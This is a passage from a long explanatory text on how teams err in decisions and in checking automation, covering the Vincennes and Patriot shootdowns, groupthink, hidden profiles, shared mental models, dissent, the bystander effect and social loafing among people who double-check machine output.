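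In *The Vincennes Incident*, Roberts and Dotterway treat the swap only as a possible cause of the confusion. For her earlier master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), which Roberts supervised, Dotterway compared the recorded data with witnesses' memories and interviewed Rogers. She concluded that the analysis supported Rogers's account of a second aircraft and that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought. Cox presents the swap as fact, which seems too strong.

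Fogarty's own timeline gives some support for the proposed track mix-up. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the display showed an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Flight 655 was then flying at about 360 knots. The crew remembered 445 knots, and the match with the displayed speed is hard to dismiss. Fogarty concluded that no mix-up had occurred, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But the proposed mistake involved 4474, so his finding doesn't seem to address it.

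The altitude fits the track-number explanation less well, because track 4474 was at 11,900 feet when the operator selected it, well above the 7,800 feet that people remembered. The same display would also have shown that the track was 110 miles away in a different direction. The swap could have produced a false speed and the idea of a descent, but someone still had to overlook the range or leave it out when passing on the answer. People were less likely to double-check a report that matched what everyone expected. So the track-number explanation and scenario fulfilment are competing accounts of where the false report came from, but together they can help explain why it went uncorrected.

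The psychologist Gary Klein's work suggests a kinder view of the senior officers. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes how fire commanders and other experienced people make fast decisions. They recognise a situation as a familiar type, so they know what to do and what should happen next, and they rarely compare several options. If events don't match, they think again. Rogers's decision at 20 miles looks a lot like this. He expected an attacking F-14 to use its radar, noticed that nobody had detected that radar, and waited.

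On this account, Rogers recognised a familiar pattern from partly false reports, and the last one removed his reason to hesitate. His decision did not require him to distort any of them. The account works much less well for the information coordinator, whose own display contradicted him. There may be no single psychological explanation for the whole team's behaviour. The identification supervisor had badly designed equipment, the coordinator misread or misheard something, and the two officers at the top believed people who were usually right.

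### Would a correct report have changed the decision?

Crowe did not think the errors decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have remained an unidentified contact that the crew assumed to be hostile, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way, because it had left an airfield that the military also used, was heading straight for the ship during a battle, and did not answer warnings. Even at 13,000 feet, it could have attacked within the next nine miles, which left little time to find out more.

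But most of those clues could not distinguish a fighter from an airliner. Both could leave Bandar Abbas and fly towards the ship. The absence of a fighter radar signal also fit both, because an F-14 can switch off its radar and an airliner has no fighter radar. The pilot's failure to answer the ship's warnings was weak evidence too. The warnings on the military channel addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", and an airline pilot who heard one could easily have assumed it was meant for someone else. Cox counts seven warnings on the military distress channel, three on the international one, and none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to listen to the international channel.

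Altitude was more informative. Fogarty called it one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent. An airliner on a short flight to Dubai climbs steadily to 14,000 feet. A fighter might climb too, but an airliner would be very unlikely to dive suddenly towards the ship. The false report of a descent therefore did more damage than, say, an error about the aircraft's exact position in its airway would have done.

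Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his own computers. Both still considered Rogers's decision to fire reasonable given what people had told him. Crowe was the most forgiving of the three, and he persuaded the Secretary of Defense to withdraw a letter of censure that Crist had issued to the senior air-warfare officer.

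The timing partly supports Crowe. Rogers asked for permission to fire at 06:51, about two minutes before the false reports of a dive reached him, so those reports cannot have created his belief in a threat. But he then let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because one piece of evidence was missing. Since he was willing to wait for that reason, he might well have waited a little longer if he had heard that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet. Crowe's argument is therefore more convincing about the F-14 label than about the altitude.

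All three officers were judging their own service, and they approved a finding that no American had been negligent. Their recommendations were more critical. Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, especially those that arrive just before the captain decides to fire. Fogarty proposed that some target drones in missile exercises should fly like airliners, with the right transponder codes, close to simulated attackers, so that crews could practise recognising harmless aircraft. A reviewer who trains only on files with something wrong in them similarly gets no practice at recognising harmless ones.

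### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Crews can also make fatal mistakes by believing the computer, as crews of the American Patriot air-defence system did during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March, the system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars, and a Patriot battery shot it down, killing both men on board. In April, the system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles hit it and killed its pilot.

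A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado reported in 2004 that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's transponder was not working, so the aircraft did not identify itself as friendly. The Patriot's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had trained to recognise general types of threat but had little practice at spotting false alarms. In 2005 a US Defense Science Board task force added that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software.

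The Patriot crews relied too much on their system, whereas Rogers's team on the Vincennes had correct measurements and believed their own account instead. Telling everyone to trust the display more would have helped Rogers's team but not the Tornado, and telling them to trust it less might have done the reverse.

Both crews would have benefited from a second, independent source of information. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Vincennes had a working radio link to Sides, but nobody used it to question whether the aircraft was an F-14.

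## How groups settle on one view: groupthink, shared mental models and unshared information

The crew of the Vincennes mistakenly identified an aircraft as an F-14 within minutes, in the middle of a gun battle. Groups with far more time can do just as badly. In April 1961 the United States landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy and his advisers had discussed the plan for weeks. Irving Janis proposed groupthink to explain why such able people had approved it.

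### Janis's chain from conditions to bad decisions

Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out Janis's theory as a causal chain. Certain conditions create a strong drive to agree, which shows up as eight symptoms. The symptoms lead to seven faults in how the group decides, and those faults make a good outcome unlikely.

| Link in the chain | What Janis included |
|---|---|
| Conditions | A cohesive group. Faults in its organisation: isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option, no methodical procedure, members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. A stressful situation: outside threats with little hope of a better plan than the leader's, and low self-esteem after failures, difficult tasks or moral dilemmas. |
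| Symptoms | Members feel invulnerable, assume they are morally right, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Self-appointed "mindguards" keep bad news out. |
| Faults in deciding | The group considers too few options and too few goals, does not re-examine its favourite, and never goes back to options it rejected. It looks for little information, favours what supports its choice, and makes no backup plan. |

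Janis thought a group had to be cohesive for groupthink to occur, but that cohesion alone would not cause it.

The Bay of Pigs invasion shows how groupthink is supposed to lead to bad decisions. Kennedy's advisers were a close group that had just won an election. One of them, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, had serious doubts but said little in the meetings, and the president's brother Robert privately told him to stop pressing his doubts. The group underrated Castro's army and air force. Its backup plan was for the invading exiles to escape to mountains about 80 miles away, across swamps.

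Eighteen months later, many of the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis. This time Kennedy brought in outside experts, split his advisers into smaller groups and stayed away from some of their meetings. Janis used the contrast to argue that a cohesive group can avoid groupthink if it organises its discussions well.

### What happened when researchers tested it

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, found fewer than two dozen empirical studies from the theory's first 25 years, although textbooks were already teaching the theory as fact. One difficulty is that the theory has 24 variables and Janis did not say how to measure most of them. It is also unclear whether groupthink needs every condition or gets worse as more are present. Turner and Pratkanis found no published evidence for either version.

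In a 1977 laboratory experiment, Matie Flowers tested how cohesion and leadership style affect a team's decisions. Teams of students played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Some teams were made up of friends and others of strangers, and Flowers had trained some leaders to invite ideas and others to push their own. Teams with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members knew each other made no difference.

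In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) reviewed this experiment and ten other laboratory studies and found weak or no support for cohesion as a cause of groupthink. Some results were the opposite of what the theory predicts. In three of the studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. This would make sense if people find it easier to disagree with colleagues they trust.

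The evidence for the role of leadership was much stronger. Four studies found that groups with directive or power-seeking leaders shared less information, considered fewer options, or both. But Aldag and Fuller point out that this is close to true by definition, since a group will obviously discuss few options if its leader pushes one and discourages talk about the others. The experiments needed to show that such groups then make worse decisions, and few of the experiments did.

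Turner and Pratkanis count Flowers among the researchers who found no harm to performance. But according to Esser, she did not assess the quality of the decisions, so her experiment can't show whether performance suffered.

Won-Woo Park later ran the largest test, putting 256 students into 64 groups and measuring all 24 of the theory's variables while they role-played a difficult decision. According to Aldag, only two of the theory's 23 predictions held up, and seven relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Park still called the theory partially correct, which seems too favorable a reading of these results.

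Defenders of Janis can reply that students who met an hour ago have little in common with a president's inner circle. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, notes that the decisions in Park's experiment had no real consequences. Cohesion also means several things. One meta-analysis that Esser discusses found no overall link between cohesion and decision quality, but it found hints that large groups held together by personal liking might make worse decisions than groups committed to a task. These objections to the experiments are fair, but they don't supply the missing evidence for the theory, and neither do most of the case studies.

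Janis chose most of his cases because they had ended badly, and people who know a decision failed tend to assume the process was bad. Esser and a colleague tried to study the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986, more systematically. They found 88 relevant statements in the official report, and twice as many pointed towards groupthink as against it. But they had no successful launch for comparison, and none of the statements was about cohesion, which Janis considered essential.

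Clark McCauley reexamined Janis's cases and found that the groups had been cohesive in the good decisions as well as the bad ones. He also divided the missile crisis, Janis's best example of avoiding groupthink, into two stages. Kennedy's advisers first agreed very quickly that they needed a tough military response, which McCauley classified as groupthink. They then weighed the options carefully and chose a naval blockade.

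The most careful of the case studies gave Janis's theory more support. Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared historians' accounts of ten decisions with descriptions of an ideal groupthink group and an ideal vigilant one. Their results matched the way Janis had classified his cases. They also found that organisational faults were strongly linked to the drive to agree, while cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to it.

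### Groupthink without Janis's conditions

Robert Baron (2005), in *So Right It's Wrong*, drew a different lesson from the poor results. He argued that self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and a false sense of unanimity are very common and can occur without Janis's conditions. People who have just met will go along with a majority, even on a simple question about what they can see. He proposed a shorter list of causes: members identify with the group, know what it expects them to think, and lack confidence in their own judgement.

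This would explain why experimenters who varied cohesion often saw no effect, since the symptoms may have been present in both kinds of group. It would also make the problem more relevant to the grant office, where three near-strangers might go quiet as readily as old friends. But it would make the symptoms much less useful for diagnosis. If most groups have them, including groups that decide well, finding them after a disaster does little to explain it. Janis insisted that a case of groupthink should show practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions and the faults.

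The parts of groupthink theory that have held up are mostly about procedure. A leader who announces a preference early narrows the discussion, and groups without a method for working through the options seem to do worse. There is also some support for the theory's claim that a faulty decision process leads to bad outcomes. Janis and two colleagues examined 19 international crises and found that the more faults there were in the American decision process, the worse the outcome tended to be. However, the historians they relied on knew how each crisis had ended, which may have influenced their accounts of the process.

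For the office, this suggests that the manager should speak last and the three should follow a checklist. It gives no reason to break up a team just because its members get on well.

McCauley distinguished between members who come to believe the group's view and members who only go along with it in public. In one of the experiments Esser reviewed, groups tended to adopt a directive leader's solution even though members privately agreed with it less. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because a secret vote would expose merely public agreement but wouldn't help a group whose members all sincerely believed the same mistake.

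### When the group knows the answer but never puts it together

A group can also make a bad decision when nobody is holding back a doubt. According to the review *Making better decisions in groups* (2017), members can lose their independence because they are too similar from the start or because they adapt to each other as they talk. Even when members start with usefully different information, they sometimes discuss little of it.

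Suppose the city can pay for one more roof this year, and the three reviewers have to choose between a house on Mill Lane and one on Park Road. Five equally important facts bear on the choice.

| Reviewer | Facts favouring Mill Lane | Facts favouring Park Road | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | The owner has lost her job | The roof is older; the owner applied first | Park Road |
| Surveyor | The beams are rotting | The roof is older; the owner applied first | Park Road |
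| Manager | The office wrongly refused her last year | The roof is older; the owner applied first | Park Road |
| All three together | Three facts | Two facts | Mill Lane |

Everyone starts out preferring Park Road because they each know two facts that favor it and one that doesn't. They would vote for it unanimously, even though another option is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because only someone who has all the facts can see which option is best.

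Discussion may not solve the problem, because facts everyone knows are more likely to come up than facts only one person knows. Suppose each of the three reviewers mentions any fact they know 70% of the time, independently of the others. All three know the age of the roof, so it comes up 97.3% of the time. Only the surveyor knows about the beams, so they come up 70% of the time. The group chooses Mill Lane only if all three private facts come up, which happens in 34.3% of meetings.

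Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) introduced an experiment on whether groups pool facts that only some members know in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose one of three candidates for student president, and one candidate was clearly the best on the full set of facts. When every member had read all the facts, 67% of students preferred that candidate before discussion, and 83% of groups chose that candidate. When the experimenters divided the candidate's good points among the members, about 23% of students preferred that candidate before discussion, and only 18% of groups chose that candidate. Discussion therefore helped only the groups whose members already had all the facts.

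Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) later combined 65 such studies, with 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also spent far more of their discussion on common facts than on private ones. Groups that discussed more of the private facts made better decisions. Groups that met face to face did no better than groups that communicated by computer.

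These figures don't measure how often real groups fail this way, because the experimenters arranged the facts so that the shared ones pointed to the wrong answer. In ordinary work, shared facts probably point to the right answer most of the time. A hidden profile is still a plausible problem for a team that chose its members for their different expertise. It is also hard for members to notice, because the meeting is friendly and everyone agrees.

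Sharing private facts may not be enough for a group to make the right choice. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2003) studied people working alone. They gave each person part of the information, let them form a preference, and then gave them the rest. Many kept their first choice even though they now had enough information to see that it was wrong. They judged new facts that supported their preference to be more important and more believable than facts that didn't.

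This suggests that the three reviewers should write down what they know before they state a preference. Another remedy is to tell everyone what each member knows about. If the clerk knows that only the surveyor has been on the roof, he has a reason to ask the surveyor about the beams. In a 1995 experiment by Stasser and two colleagues, groups discussed more of the private information when members were told in advance who was the expert on each candidate.

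### Shared mental models

Teams do need to share some knowledge. A shared mental model is the common picture team members hold of the task, the equipment and each other, which they use to predict what comes next. A surgeon's assistant relies on one when handing over the right instrument before the surgeon asks. Janis's theory treats agreement mainly as a danger, whereas research on shared mental models began from the observation that experts working under pressure coordinate with surprisingly little talk.

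The US Navy paid for much of this research after the loss of Flight 655. Its programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) studied the kind of team that had worked in the Vincennes's control room. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas collected the results in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998). In one line of work, researchers taught naval teams to recognise when stress was building and to send each other information before being asked. Leaders also learned to give short, regular summaries of the situation. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty (1999) reported in *Adaptive Team Coordination* that trained teams improved and outperformed untrained teams.

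*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of team cognition, which covers shared mental models and members' knowledge of who knows what. Teams that scored higher on team cognition worked together better, were more motivated and performed better. The link with performance remained after allowing for teamwork and motivation. Much of this evidence is correlational, so part of the link may be due to successful teams having had more time to develop a shared understanding.

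Researchers often measure a shared mental model by asking each team member how closely various parts of the job are related. They compare the members' answers with each other to measure similarity, and with experts' answers to measure accuracy. Three reviewers who all give the same wrong answers would score perfectly on similarity but poorly on accuracy.

Suppose everyone in the grant office wrongly believes that the AI compares the address on the invoice with the address on the application. The clerk skips the comparison, the surveyor isn't surprised, and the manager sees no gap in the file. They work quickly and hardly need to speak to each other. A team whose members agreed less about what the AI does would be slower, but somebody might ask who checks the addresses.

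People who can predict each other don't need to explain themselves. This silence is the main risk in good coordination, because explaining is one of the ways a group finds out that it has misunderstood something.

Studies that score accuracy and similarity separately suggest that accuracy deserves at least as much attention. Bryan Edwards and colleagues (2006) followed 83 two-person teams as they learned a complex computer game over two weeks, and accuracy predicted their performance better than similarity did. Beng-Chong Lim and Katherine Klein (2006) studied 71 military teams in Singapore and found that both mattered. Accuracy here means agreement with experts, so if the experts also wrongly believe that the AI checks addresses, a team that shares the mistake will still score high on accuracy.

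TADMUS researchers also worked on accuracy. They designed a display that gave much more information than a label reading "F-14". It listed the evidence for and against an aircraft being a threat, and the assumptions a person would need to make to keep believing it was one. In one training exercise, an instructor told officers to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had shown their assessment to be wrong, and asked them to explain why. When they had an explanation, the instructor ruled it out and asked for another. The exercise is easy to use in a team that already shares a view because nobody has to disagree with a colleague.

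### Ending the search too early

Hidden profiles happen because group members fail to share what they know. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) asked what happens when members share everything.

In the experiments, ten managers repeatedly hired from ten groups of candidates. After each hire, the manager learned whether it had succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw the results of all ten managers. In some runs one group of candidates was better than the rest, and in others all ten groups were equally good. The managers had to balance trying groups they knew little about against hiring from groups that had done well so far.

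The first managers were simulated learners that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They started with no prejudice, and none of the shared information was lost or distorted. When one group was better, the managers who shared results identified it about 170 rounds sooner, out of 1,000, and earned 2.1% more than those who did not share.

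When all the groups were equally good, sharing results made no difference to earnings but changed who got hired. Taken together, managers working alone gave each group about 10% of the jobs, while managers who shared results gave more than half the jobs to a few groups and less than 1% to some others.

The cause is early luck. Suppose the first few candidates from the green group happen to do well. A manager working alone may favour green as a result, but a colleague with different luck will favour blue, and across ten managers the preferences roughly even out. If the managers pool their results, all ten see the same lucky streak and favour green. Few of them then hire from blue, so they see too few results to correct its poor start. In a later version of the paper, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, Gao and Bai trace both results to this early end to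 exploration, which saves time if the leading option is the best one but creates an unfounded preference if the options are equally good.

Gao and Bai repeated the experiment with 2,000 people, who played for real bonuses over 50 rounds and knew the candidate groups only by colour. Sharing raised their earnings by 17% when one group was better. When all groups were equal, one group received more than half of the final-round hires in over 78% of the trials. Copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, concentrated hiring even more, giving about 80% of the jobs to one group. The researchers gave the model the results as written summaries, which may have affected its choices, and newer models might behave differently.

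Rational learning probably doesn't fully explain the human results. One participant "watched which one the other people were voting for and followed their lead," which is closer to copying than to weighing the evidence. Gao and Bai acknowledge that neither the people nor GPT-4o behaved like ideal Bayesian learners. The simulated learners provide stronger evidence because they reasoned correctly.

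A review team faces the same trade-off when it decides where to look. If the three reviewers share a record of which builders have sent in false invoices, they will find a dishonest builder faster than if each kept a private list. But if a builder's first few invoices happened to be clean, none of the reviewers may ever look closely at that builder again. In Gao and Bai's simulations, more exploratory ways of choosing reduced the concentration but didn't remove it. The office could check a few randomly chosen files each week, whatever the builder's record.

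### Assigned and authentic dissent

Janis recommended nine precautions. For example, leaders should hold back their preferences, and groups should bring in outside experts and meet again before making a decision final. He also wanted at least one devil's advocate at every meeting, someone assigned to argue against the favoured option. Assigning the role takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to disagree.

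David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that simply worked towards a consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that a person assigned to play devil's advocate could replace one who really disagreed. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate. This held even when the others knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned argument. In related work, Nemeth found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think up more support for what they already believed.

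One explanation is that a colleague who sincerely disagrees is taking a risk, so the others have to wonder what that person has seen. The group can't change a devil's advocate's mind, and it knows the objections will stop when the meeting ends. It may also feel that it has considered the opposing view once it has listened to the devil's advocate.

Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) found a similar result with 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups whose members all favour the same option tend to look for information that supports it. Including a member who preferred a different option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

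A dissenter can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and four colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hidden profile with four job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference almost never found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even if every member was wrong at the start, because they discussed the candidates for longer and shared more of what each person knew. They did better still if one member started with the right answer.

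An office can't order its staff to disagree sincerely, but it can preserve the disagreement that already exists. If the clerk, the surveyor and the manager each write down a verdict before they talk, any differences are recorded before the most confident person speaks. They can then start with the file on which they differ. If all three have written the same verdict, they have no authentic dissenter, and asking one of them to argue the other side is probably better than nothing.

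## Diffused responsibility: what happens to effort when someone else is also checking

Having the clerk, the surveyor and the manager each write down a verdict before they talk is useful only if each of them has read the file. All three know that two other people are looking at the same application, and that alone can change how much effort they put in.

A clerk who notices the odd address but leaves it for the surveyor to raise shows diffusion of responsibility, while one who skims the file and misses it shows social loafing. A manager who later finds the bad payment can't tell from the form which happened.

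### The seizure on the intercom

In 1964, newspapers inaccurately reported that 38 people in New York had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese from their apartments and that none had helped. *Bystander Apathy* recounts how the story inspired the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to ask whether people are less likely to help when others are present.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to talk about college life over an intercom. Each student heard one, two or five other speakers, all of them recorded. One speaker said he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what the other listeners were doing. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room.

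| People who could help, including the student | Left the room before the fit ended | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the students who thought nobody else could hear eventually went for help. Of those who believed four others were listening, 38% did not go for help within the six minutes the experimenters allowed.

Darley and Latané suggest three reasons why people are less likely to help when others are present. Everyone present shares the duty to help, so each person feels less of it. They would also share the blame if nobody helped. And a bystander who can't see the others can assume that one of them has already gone for help and that a second person would only get in the way.

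The students who stayed put were worried. Many had trembling hands, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about whether to act when the time ran out. Students in the larger groups said that knowing others were listening had not affected them, but the timings suggest it had. An office therefore probably can't find out whether its reviewers rely on each other just by asking them.

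If the bystanders acted independently, the figures in the table imply that the victim had about an 85% chance of getting help by the end of the fit, whether there were one, two or five bystanders. Each person was less likely to help in a larger group, but the extra people almost exactly made up for this. However, help came later in the largest group, where nobody had acted after 45 seconds, compared with about half of lone bystanders.

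The groups with one and five bystanders had only 13 students each, so the near-perfect balance is partly luck. Afterwards, about a third of the students ticked "I thought it must be some sort of fake" on a list of thoughts, although the experimenters judged from the students' behaviour that almost all had believed the seizure was real.

A clerk reviewing a file is in a somewhat better position than these students, who had no assigned job, because the clerk has been given the file and asked for an answer. But a required signature only makes the clerk answer. Responsibility for complaining about the address can still spread across the team.

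### Pulling less hard on the rope

People pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too, and they clap more quietly in a group. In a 1993 meta-analysis of such effects, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams argued that this happens because people work on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to help bring about a result they value.

On this account, people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague is already doing well, when their own contribution merely duplicates another's, and when the task seems to have little value. Reviewing a good AI system in a team comes close to meeting all of these conditions by design. The three reviewers read the same file, the AI is nearly always right, and the record shows only that the office approved the payment. A surveyor who spends an hour on a sound application produces no visible result.

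Working with others can also make people try harder. People often do better at simple, well-practised tasks when others are present, and they may compete if individual results are visible. Some put in extra effort to make up for a colleague who is doing badly.

A more general objection to worrying about loafing at work is that people sometimes work harder in groups. The University of Münster's *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen* summarises laboratory studies in which they did, and reports that its researchers repeated the results outside the laboratory. A central trigger was the feeling that other members depended on them. In 2022 Hüffmeier and four colleagues, some of them from the same research programme, argued that groups in field settings often work harder instead of loafing.

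Cymek, one of the Berlin researchers who study double checks, suspects however that loafing is larger in real workplaces, because participants in a laboratory feel watched. Both views could be right, but for different jobs. In most teams, people do different tasks, so anyone who slacks off leaves a visible gap. With a second check, both people know that the other is there to catch their lapses, so evidence from ordinary teamwork may not apply.

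### Sharing the checks in a chemical plant

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin built a simulated chemical plant to see what happens when two people check the same automation (Cymek et al., 2016). For 48 minutes, each participant did three jobs at once: calculating how much of each chemical to order, opening and closing valves to replace coolant, and checking an automated system that diagnosed one reaction chamber after another.

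The system might display "temperature high" and propose to cool the chamber. To verify this, a participant had to click on two readings and compare them with the diagnosis. Participants who found an error could take over manually. If a participant clicked on nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and another soon replaced it, so skipping a check took no effort and left more time for the other jobs.

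In half the conditions, participants worked alone. In the other half, each participant met a partner who would share the checking from the next workstation, behind a partition. Each person still handled the ordering and the coolant alone. The researchers said they would score only the team, so an error caught by one partner would count for both.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Between them, the two partners checked 125 different diagnoses. The pair did about 50% more checking than a lone person but covered only 11% more diagnoses, because much of their work overlapped. If both had checked as many as people working alone did and chosen which ones independently, they would have covered about 137.

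The gap widened with time. People working alone checked slightly more as they got used to the task, while people with a partner checked slightly less. Those with a partner knew that they shared responsibility, but they rated their motivation as highly as those working alone did.

Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the entire benefit of a second person, which goes a little beyond their results. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 36 participants could easily miss a modest gain. The automation also never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many errors they caught.

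Other experiments in the series did include failures. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 people into three groups. Those who shared the monitoring checked less than those working alone and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The loss was smaller in the third group, which also shared the monitoring but expected the researchers to track each person's performance and report it back.

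Cymek extended this in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which reports two experiments with the same three kinds of group. People who shared the work and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined result was no better than one person's. When partners expected individual feedback, each did about as well as someone working alone, and the pair caught more failures than a single person.

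By the earlier arithmetic, a 25% loss would not normally cancel out the benefit of a second reviewer. So either the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the people working alone were already catching nearly all of them.

The promised feedback was due only after the experiment, so people must have checked better because they expected it, not because they learned from it. That makes it one of the easier remedies for the grant office to adopt. The office could record what each reviewer found in files with known faults and tell them privately at the end of the month. It would also have to count unfounded objections, or reviewers could look diligent by objecting to everything.

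### Checking one after the other

In the chemical plant, partners worked at the same time and could not see each other's checks. Offices more often pass a file from one reviewer to the next, so the second may see what the first decided.

Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. When the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, participants spent less time on the document and missed more errors. This did not happen when the earlier reviewer was less reliable.

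Being told that a colleague is good seems to matter less than seeing it. Bertović had people look for cracks and pores in ultrasound images of a copper component that another inspector had already examined, and told some of them that this inspector was highly experienced. The inspector had found only 66% of the flaws, so both groups could see that there was work left to do. People who heard the praise found as many of the remaining flaws as people who did not. The comparison had no group working alone, so both groups may still have loafed a little.

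In 2022 Cymek and Dietrich Manzey used the chemical plant setting again, with two people doing a quality check in sequence, alongside other tasks as before. In one experiment the second person did not see the first person's ratings, and neither of them loafed. In the other, the second person saw the ratings of a partner who was almost always right. These participants checked far less than people working alone and missed more defects. They didn't put the effort they saved into the tasks that were theirs alone, so the loafing is harder to defend as a sensible use of time.

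The people who checked first kept up their effort even though someone would check after them. Cymek attributes this to the fact that a colleague was going to see their work. Showing the first verdict to the second reviewer can therefore improve the first reviewer's work while harming the second's. Pairs in both experiments still caught more defects than people working alone.

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the other tasks. Participants looked for the letter E in grainy images that imitated mammograms, and had to ignore the letter F. The images stayed blurred until participants moved a small sharpening window over them with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each image they uncovered and for how long. Only a tenth of the 320 images contained an E. A coloured frame warned participants who were taking too long, but nothing forced them to stop.

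Sixty people took part in the experiment with hidden marks and 57 in the one with visible marks. In the visible-marks experiment, participants who checked second saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but were scripted by Cymek. The scripted partner marked every E correctly for the first three quarters of the session and then stopped, as if tired.

| Experiment and measure | Working alone | Checking first | Checking second | Pair combined |
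|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden: letters found out of 9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Marks visible: letters found out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks visible: false alarms in 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

The first row gives the average for each quarter of the session, and the second row covers only the last quarter, when the scripted marks had stopped.

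With the marks hidden, pairs found 71% of the letters and people working alone found 40%. Two independent people with the solo rate would have found about 64%, so there was no sign of loafing. With the marks visible, pairs found 67%, so hiding the marks made almost no difference to the pairs' results. People who checked second spent significantly less time than those who checked first, but not significantly less than people working alone.

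A second person helped a lot here but little in the 2016 chemical plant, probably in part because the tasks differed. In the plant, anyone who clicked on both readings could verify a diagnosis, so one diligent person could have done nearly everything. In the letter search, people uncovered almost 90% of each image and still missed most of the letters, so a second searcher was useful. People who find a task difficult may also feel less dispensable. The other reason is workload, which Cymek favours as the explanation for the difference from the 2022 results. Someone with two other jobs to do has more to gain from leaving a check to a colleague, and most reviewers in real offices have other work too.

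The result with visible marks needs careful interpretation because the pairs never worked together. Cymek combined the scores of people who checked first with those of people who checked after an almost perfect scripted partner. The real first checkers found only about 45% of the letters, so someone following one of them would soon have noticed the gaps and might have searched harder.

Cymek suggests using this in training. A new screener could check after a colleague who is good but not perfect. The screener would learn where to look from the colleague's correct marks, and would learn from what the colleague missed that a second look is worthwhile. The grant office could do the same by having a new surveyor work through old files in which the clerk had missed something.

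### When a robot checks first

A person who reviews an AI recommendation is the second checker, even with no human colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people put in less effort when a machine has checked before them, as they do when a person has.

The 42 participants, all students, searched pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. Half worked with a robot arm called Panda as a team partner. They watched it pass a camera over a tray of boards, heard it working behind a partition, and then received boards with red marks around the defects. The others knew about the robot but worked on their own unmarked boards. The researchers had scripted Panda's marks to show every defect in the first three quarters of the session and miss five in the last quarter.

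On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five defects, while people working with the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, spent the same time on it, and said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task.

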